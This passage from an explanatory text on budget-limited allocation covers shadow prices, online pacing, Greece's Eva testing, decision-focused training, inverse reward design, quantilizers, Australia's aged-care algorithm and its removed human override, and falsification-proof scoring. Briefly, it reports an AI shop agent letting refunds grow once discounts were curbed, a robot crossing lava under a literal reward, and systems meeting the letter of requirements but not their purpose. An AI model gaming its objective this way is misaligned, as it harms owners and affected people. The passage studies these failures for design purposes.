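The charge depends on the shadow price, which is the payoff that one more unit of budget would bring in. Write v̂ᵢ for the predicted payoff of case *i*, cᵢ for its cost and λ for the shadow price. Then:

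select case *i* if v̂ᵢ > λ × cᵢ

Suppose a tax office has 5,000 hours of examiner time and four kinds of return to choose from.

| Kind of return | Number | Chance of an error | Size of the error | Expected payoff | Hours per audit | Payoff per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 80% | $500 | $400 | 2 | $200 |
| Complex | 100 | 50% | $30,000 | $15,000 | 100 | $150 |
| Medium | 200 | 40% | $10,000 | $4,000 | 10 | $400 |
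| Large | 50 | 25% | $100,000 | $25,000 | 40 | $625 |

If the office ranks returns by the chance of an error, it audits all the small returns and 30 complex ones, and collects $850,000. If it ranks them by expected payoff, it audits the large returns and 30 complex ones, and collects $1.7 million.

To find the shadow price, the office can start with a high price and lower it until the audits worth doing fill the available hours. At $300 an hour, only the large and medium returns are worth auditing, and they take 4,000 hours. At $200, the small returns break even, and 500 of them fill the last 1,000 hours. The total is now $2.25 million. A complex return pays far more than a small one, but the office should not audit it because the same 100 hours would bring in more, $20,000, from small returns.

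When all the cases are available at once, this rule picks the same ones as ranking by payoff per unit of cost. A price is more useful when a case needs two scarce resources, such as examiners and lawyers, because the office can add the charges for both. It also helps when cases arrive one at a time and each must be decided before the next arrives.

Balseiro and Mirrokni (2022), in *Robust Online Allocation with Dual Mirror Descent*, describe a method that learns the price as it goes:

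1. When a case arrives, take the action with the largest payoff after subtracting the price of the resources it uses, provided enough budget is left.
2. Compare the budget used with an even pace of spending.
3. Raise the price if spending is ahead of that pace, and lower it if spending is behind.

In its simplest form, the update is:

new price = old price + step size × (budget used − even pace)

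If the tax office spreads 5,000 hours evenly over 250 days, it has 20 hours a day. With a step size of 0.5, a day whose audits take 50 hours raises the price of an hour from $200 to $215, and a day with no audits lowers it by $10. Balseiro and Mirrokni report that the method came close to the best allocation in hindsight on synthetic data for an advertising problem. Google has used it to help advertisers spend their budgets. Spending at an even pace works badly if the best cases come late. A fund whose strongest applicants all apply in December would have only about a twelfth of its money left for them.

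The shadow price accounts for cost, but the system must still predict the right payoff. An advertiser that measures payoff in clicks will use the method to buy clicks efficiently, whether or not they lead to sales. A hospital needs to predict illness or the effect of care instead of spending, and a platform needs a tested surrogate index instead of this week's clicks.

### Spending part of the budget on learning

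The rule also needs a prediction for every kind of case, but the fund's records contain no project like D. Exploration means spending part of the budget on uncertain cases to learn their payoff. Random checks of rejected cases do this outside the system, but an allocation rule can also explore through its normal allocations.

Greece used such a rule, called Eva, in the summer and autumn of 2020, when it had far fewer Covid-19 tests than arriving travellers. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*. Travellers filled in a form before they arrived, giving their age, sex and where they were coming from. Eva then worked as follows:

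1. It grouped travellers into types, using a statistical method that picked out the characteristics most useful for predicting infection.
2. Each day it estimated the infection rate of every type from recent test results. If a type had few results, it moved the estimate towards the average of similar types.
3. It gave each type an index, equal to the estimated infection rate plus a credit for uncertainty, and sent the tests at each border crossing to the types with the highest index.
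4. Because results took up to two days, it allowed for tests still at the laboratory, so that it did not keep testing a type it was about to know well.

The credit in the third step is worth giving because knowledge is useful for many days. Suppose a crossing has 100 tests a day for 30 days. Staff know that 1% of one type of traveller are infected. For a second type, there is a 90% chance that nobody is infected and a 10% chance that 5% are, which averages 0.5%. A rule that ranks types by their average rate will never test the second type. Using the first day's tests on the second type instead of the first detects 0.5 fewer infections on average. But if the rate turns out to be 5%, the crossing can detect four more infections on each of the other 29 days. Allowing for the 10% chance of this, the expected gain over those days is 11.6 detections.

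Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and two to four times as many at the peak of the season. They also estimate that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published figures, such as cases or deaths per head, which were poor predictors of infection among people who travelled. Greece did not run these other rules, so their results had to be modelled. The comparisons also measure the whole system and do not isolate the gain from exploration. Eva's task was easier than the fund's because it counted every infected traveller equally, which is a sensible target for a border test, and so did not have to account for the size of the payoff.

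The IRS uses targeted audits to collect money and separate random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson and colleagues asked whether a single system could do both. Their method sorts returns into bins by predicted revenue, gives more audits to the bins with higher predictions, and chooses returns at random within each bin. Every return then has a known chance of being audited, so the IRS can still estimate total unpaid tax.

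Suppose the IRS can audit 100 of 10,000 tax returns. Taxpayers owe an average of $3,000 on the 1,000 returns that look promising and $100 on the other 9,000.

| Promising returns audited | Other returns audited | Revenue | Standard error of the estimate for the other 9,000 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $300,000 | No estimate |
| 80 | 20 | $242,000 | $2.0 million |
| 50 | 50 | $155,000 | $1.3 million |

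The last column is based on an assumed standard deviation of $1,000 for the amounts owed on the other returns. The total owed on those returns is $900,000, so even 50 audits give only a rough estimate of it. Henderson and colleagues found the same tension between revenue and precision in real audit data. Their method raised about as much money as the alternatives and its estimates were right on average, but they varied more. An agency can choose how much revenue to give up for precision. If it audits none of the other returns, it also cannot find a valuable type of return that its model has missed.

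### Training a model on its decisions

Better data do not help much if training reduces the wrong errors. Most models learn by reducing the average squared error of their predictions, which gives a mistake about a hopeless case the same weight as an equally large mistake about a case near the cut-off.

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart “Predict, then Optimize”*, train on the cost of the resulting decision instead. Their loss, in the terms of this subject, is the forgone payoff:

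loss = V(S(oracle)) − V(S(predicted))

Here S(predicted) is the set of cases that the model's predictions lead to. Take two projects worth 10 and 9, and money for one.

| Model | Predictions | Sum of squared errors | Project chosen | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 and 9.6 | 0.72 | Second | 1 |
| 2 | 20 and 5 | 116 | First | 0 |

By squared error, the first model is about 160 times better, yet it picks the wrong project.

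This loss is hard to train on. Small changes to the predictions usually leave the choice as it was, and then one tiny change flips it, so a training algorithm gets no hint about which way to move. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a smoother penalty that is never smaller than the true loss. With two projects and one grant, it comes to:

penalty = true difference − 2 × predicted difference, or zero if that is negative

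The first model predicts a difference of −0.2 where the true difference is 1, so its penalty is 1.4. The penalty is zero whenever a model predicts that the better project is ahead by at least half the true difference, so predictions can be badly wrong without any penalty, as the second model's are.

In experiments on choosing routes and investment portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that this training helped most when the model was too simple for the data. Such a model will get some payoffs wrong, so it matters which ones. If the model can learn the true expected payoffs, ordinary training will lead to the same decisions.

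Many organisations can't meet the method's two requirements. It needs the payoffs of rejected cases as well as selected ones, and those payoffs must measure what the organisation wants to achieve. A hospital that trained this way on next year's spending would only get better at choosing patients who will be expensive to treat.

### Choosing a model for the capacity available

An organisation that can't retrain its models can still choose better between them. The usual measure for comparing them is the area under the curve (AUC), which counts mistakes at the bottom of the list as heavily as mistakes at the top, where the money goes.

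An example in *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) has ten loan applicants, of whom five would repay. Here R stands for someone who would repay and D for someone who would default, and each list runs from the model's highest score to its lowest:

- Model A: R D R R R D R D D D
- Model B: R R R D D D R D R D

Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and Model B has 0.72. But if the lender makes three loans, it gets one default using Model A and none using Model B. Model A's higher AUC comes from how it ranks applicants near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no loans.

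*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives an illustrative comparison of two models for a team that sees a million cases a month, one in a hundred of them positive, and can review only some. The model with the higher AUC (0.770 against 0.747) caught fewer positives when the team could review the fewest cases. The paper recommends scoring each model with the decision rule and costs that the team will use.

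Besides capacity, AUC leaves out how people respond to alerts. Many systems only send an alert, and people then decide whether to act on it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service with 100 users and 20 places. Each user asks for a place with probability 0.1, or 0.6 after an alert. The value of serving a user is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the prediction model ranks users perfectly. If requests exceed places, the service draws lots.

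| Share of users alerted | Requests | People served | Average value per person served | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 20 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

Alerting 10% of users leaves five places empty. Alerting 20% fills every place exactly, but alerting 30% is slightly better because the extra requests from high-value users take places from some of the people who came without an alert. Beyond 30%, the alerts reach lower-value users, who take places from the highest-value ones. Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy alerts the larger of two groups, the one that fills all the places or the one that maximises the average value per person served.

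The best cut-off therefore depends on capacity and on how people respond. With 40 places instead of 20, the service should alert 60% of users. Chan and colleagues propose a metric called Operational AUC, which measures a model's performance only over the range of cut-offs the service would use. In a simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals, a model with an AUC of 0.806 reached up to 22.8% more patients who needed care than a model with an AUC of 0.826. Commonly used cut-offs achieved up to 40% less than the best one. These results depend on assumptions about how staff respond to alerts.

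For yes-or-no outcomes such as sepsis, Operational AUC still counts each positive as equally valuable. An organisation whose cases differ in value needs the version for continuous payoffs, which adds up the payoffs from the people served.

### Adding requirements to the payoff

One number rarely covers everything an owner cares about. Anthropic's second shop agent curbed discounts but let refunds grow, and a limit on everything the shop gave away would have covered both. Designers usually build in such limits by maximising the payoff subject to minimum or maximum values for other measures.

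Each limit also has a shadow price, which shows what the limit costs. Suppose the tax office must audit at least 800 small returns to keep coverage even, instead of the 500 it would choose. The extra 300 audits take 600 hours away from medium returns. Auditing medium returns brings in $400 an hour and auditing small ones brings in $200, so revenue falls by $120,000, or $400 for each extra audit. The government can then decide whether even coverage is worth that much.

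Limits don't repair a bad target. Fairness constraints only lowered the tax classifier's revenue, and it took a change of target to raise it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the single objective with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement is a proxy that specifies a way of measuring loss, a set of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold for acceptable loss. The system should minimise the probability that it fails a requirement drawn at random from the collection.

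Their example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose one trip in a thousand involves a hazard, and two models have these losses:

| Model | Ordinary roads | Hazards | Average over all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.1004 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.1099 |

Model A has the lower average loss but is far more dangerous. With separate thresholds of 0.12 for ordinary roads and 0.10 for hazards, Model B meets both and Model A fails the hazard threshold, because slightly smoother driving on ordinary roads can no longer make up for collisions.

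The developers would train the system on some requirements and test it on others that it has never seen. If it does much worse on the new ones, it has learned the letter of its training requirements and missed what they were for. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many new requirements are enough to measure this difference to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. Their simplest method needs:

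new requirements = 8 × ln(4/δ) / ε², each with 1/ε examples

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 requirements. A car company might generate that many, but a hospital or a housing agency would struggle to write a hundred. The requirements must also be a random sample from everything the owner cares about, and the test will miss any category that nobody thinks of. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing faithful requirements remains an open problem.

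Thresholds are risky for allocation because the system gains nothing by exceeding a requirement. If the fund turned its payoff into a requirement of at least 1.5 per round, A and B would satisfy it, and D and E would earn no extra credit. Thresholds suit side conditions such as safety or fair treatment, but the payoff itself should stay in the part that the system maximises.

### Acting cautiously on a doubtful objective

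Sometimes the owner can't say whether the stated objective is right. One response is to treat it as evidence about what the owner wants instead of as an order. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind, so the objective is good evidence about those situations and weak evidence about others:

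probability of a true objective ∝ prior probability × exp(β × true payoff that the stated objective earns in the designer's situations)

β measures how carefully the designer chose. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had a reward written for maps of grass and dirt, and then had to cross maps that also contained lava. A robot that took the reward literally went through the lava if that was the shorter route, while robots using the new method mostly avoided it.

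The fund can use the same reasoning. Suppose it adopted its rule when every successful project paid 1. Ranking by chance of success and ranking by expected payoff then picked the same projects, so the rule is equally good evidence for either aim. When projects with different payoffs arrive, the system should consider both aims. The table shows how close each choice comes to the best possible result under each aim.

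| Projects funded | If the owner wants successes | If the owner wants payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| D and E | 22% | 100% | 22% |
| A and D | 57% | 68% | 57% |

A cautious system that maximises the worst case would fund A and D. If the owner wants payoff, this earns 10.95 instead of 16, a loss of 5.05. The system could avoid that loss by asking the owner. It could also fail completely if nobody had listed payoff as a possible objective, because the method chooses only among the objectives it has.

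Quantilisation is more cautious still, and doesn't need a list of objectives. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes that a system should rank a set of ordinary options by its score, keep the top share *q*, and pick one of them at random. No option is then more than 1/*q* times as likely as it would be in a random pick from the whole set. It follows that:

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of a random pick) / q

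With *q* at 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, however bad the score is. A system that always takes the top option has no such limit.

This protection can sacrifice most of the potential payoff. Suppose a score ranks 1,000 options perfectly and a quantiliser picks uniformly at random from the top 100. It finds the best option 1% of the time. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, it still does fairly well, averaging 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best option. But if one option is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, its average payoff is 11, about 1% of what was available.

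If the top option is a catastrophe that the score has overrated, the quantiliser also picks it 1% of the time. So the case for quantilising depends on how likely the top option is to be a disaster and how bad that would be. If the top option would either gain 1,000 or lose 10,000, taking it is the better bet when the chance of a disaster is below about 9%. Owners usually use a quantiliser because they can't estimate that chance.

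This makes a quantiliser a poor fit for most of the systems described so far. The fund can lose no more than its grant on any project, and it funds new projects every year, so backing D carries little risk. A quantiliser is better suited to actions that are hard to undo, such as changing the drug dosing for a whole hospital. Even there, someone could examine the few highest-scoring options before acting, which protects against disaster without giving up the large payoff.

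### Letting people overrule the system

Examining an option helps only if the examiner has the power to change the decision. Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, took that power away from the people who assess older adults for care at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the urgency of the case.

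Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains that there are eight levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, so an error of one level changes funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and no public evidence shows whether these levels lead to good care.

Official guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to override the tool, but the manual published that November forbade it, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. The government wanted applicants across the country to get consistent results. Officials told a Senate inquiry that they had decided on the change before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

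In a report on the tool published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). He recommended a law letting the responsible official replace the tool's result if it is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to start in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has also called for an override.

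The investigation did not measure how often the tool gets the level wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that one complaint came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023, but Anderson replied that those trials involved an earlier version and earlier legislation.

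The results of challenges to the tool's decisions are also a poor guide to its error rate among everyone it assessed. Aged Care Guide reports that 132 decisions were varied or set aside and 92 affirmed, so 59% of those that reached a ruling were changed. But people who challenge a decision usually have a reason to think it is wrong, and another 215 cases ended in withdrawal.

An override can correct only the errors that assessors notice. It works well if they see something the form leaves out, such as a carer who is about to become ill, but badly if they disagree with the tool more or less at random. The doctors in the American hospital programme, for example, found no more illness than a random draw would have. The skill of Australian assessors is also uncertain, because the department did not check that all of them had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian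 ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

An override that moves one person from the seventh level to the eighth costs about A$20,000 a year, nearly enough to pay for two people at the lowest level. If the budget is fixed, the added benefit of an override, like that of any other allocation, should exceed its added cost times the shadow price. This supports limiting overrides to a set share of the budget but not forbidding them, because without exceptions the same money would go to people who need it less.

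If assessors had to record a reason for each override, the department would also have a list of cases in which a trained person thought the tool was wrong. It could follow up a random sample of these and a sample of cases that nobody overrode to learn whether the assessors or the algorithm predicted people's needs better.

### Scores that applicants can't profitably falsify

In October 2026 the department also published information about how the tool turns answers into a funding level. Anderson welcomed this, because outsiders may be able to check the rules. But applicants may also learn from them which answers lead to more money, so an organisation that wants its rules to be public needs rules that still work when people know them.

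A sharp cut-off is the easiest kind of rule to exploit. Suppose a place on a programme is worth 10,000 to an applicant, and raising a reported score by one point costs 500 in time, paperwork and risk. Anyone within 20 points of the cut-off gains by falsifying. To prevent this, the chance of getting a place has to rise gradually. Write P(s) for that chance at a score of *s*, W for the value of a place and *c* for the cost of falsifying one point. Falsifying by *x* points is not worthwhile if:

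W × [P(s + x) − P(s)] ≤ c × x

So the chance may rise by at most c/W per point, which here is 5 percentage points. Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80, the payoff of helping someone equals their true score, and there are places for half of the applicants.

| Rule | Average true score of those selected | Average spent on falsifying, per place |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 60, if everyone were honest | 70 | 0 |
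| Cut-off at 80 | 70 | 5,000 |
| Chance rises from 0 at a score of 50 to 1 at 70 | 69.2 | 0 |

With a cut-off at 60, every applicant would find it worthwhile to reach it, and the programme would need twice as many places. A cut-off at 80 selects the right people, because falsifying a score that far is worthwhile only for those with a true score of at least 60. But they spend an average of half the value of the place on doing it. The gradual rule reduces the payoff by less than one point and gives nobody a reason to lie.

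An organisation that cares only about whom it selects may prefer something in between. *Test Design Under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies an approver who wants to accept only applicants above a certain standard. The best test for the approver sets an official standard above the real one, and deserving applicants falsify their way up to it. The test also gives undeserving applicants a small chance of approval, so they have less to gain from falsifying. Whether this beats the gradual rule depends on whether the organisation counts applicants' wasted effort as a loss, which a public agency probably should.

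The gradual rule has to be set for the applicant who can falsify most cheaply. If some people can raise their score for 250 a point, for example because they can pay an adviser, the chance of selection can rise by only 2.5 percentage points per point. It then has to rise from 0% at a score of 40 to 100% at a score of 80, and the average score of those selected falls to 66.7. A random draw would give an average of 60, so the rule loses a third of what an honest ranking would gain over that.

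Checking some of the applications can recover part of this. If the agency verifies 10% of them at random and fines applicants 20,000 for lying, each false application costs the applicant an extra 2,000 on average. The chance of a place can then jump by 20 percentage points at a single score without making it worthwhile to lie. Checks and fines don't deter an applicant from making a real change to satisfy the rule, as E did with its rewritten proposal, and the only remedy for that is to reward the larger payoff.
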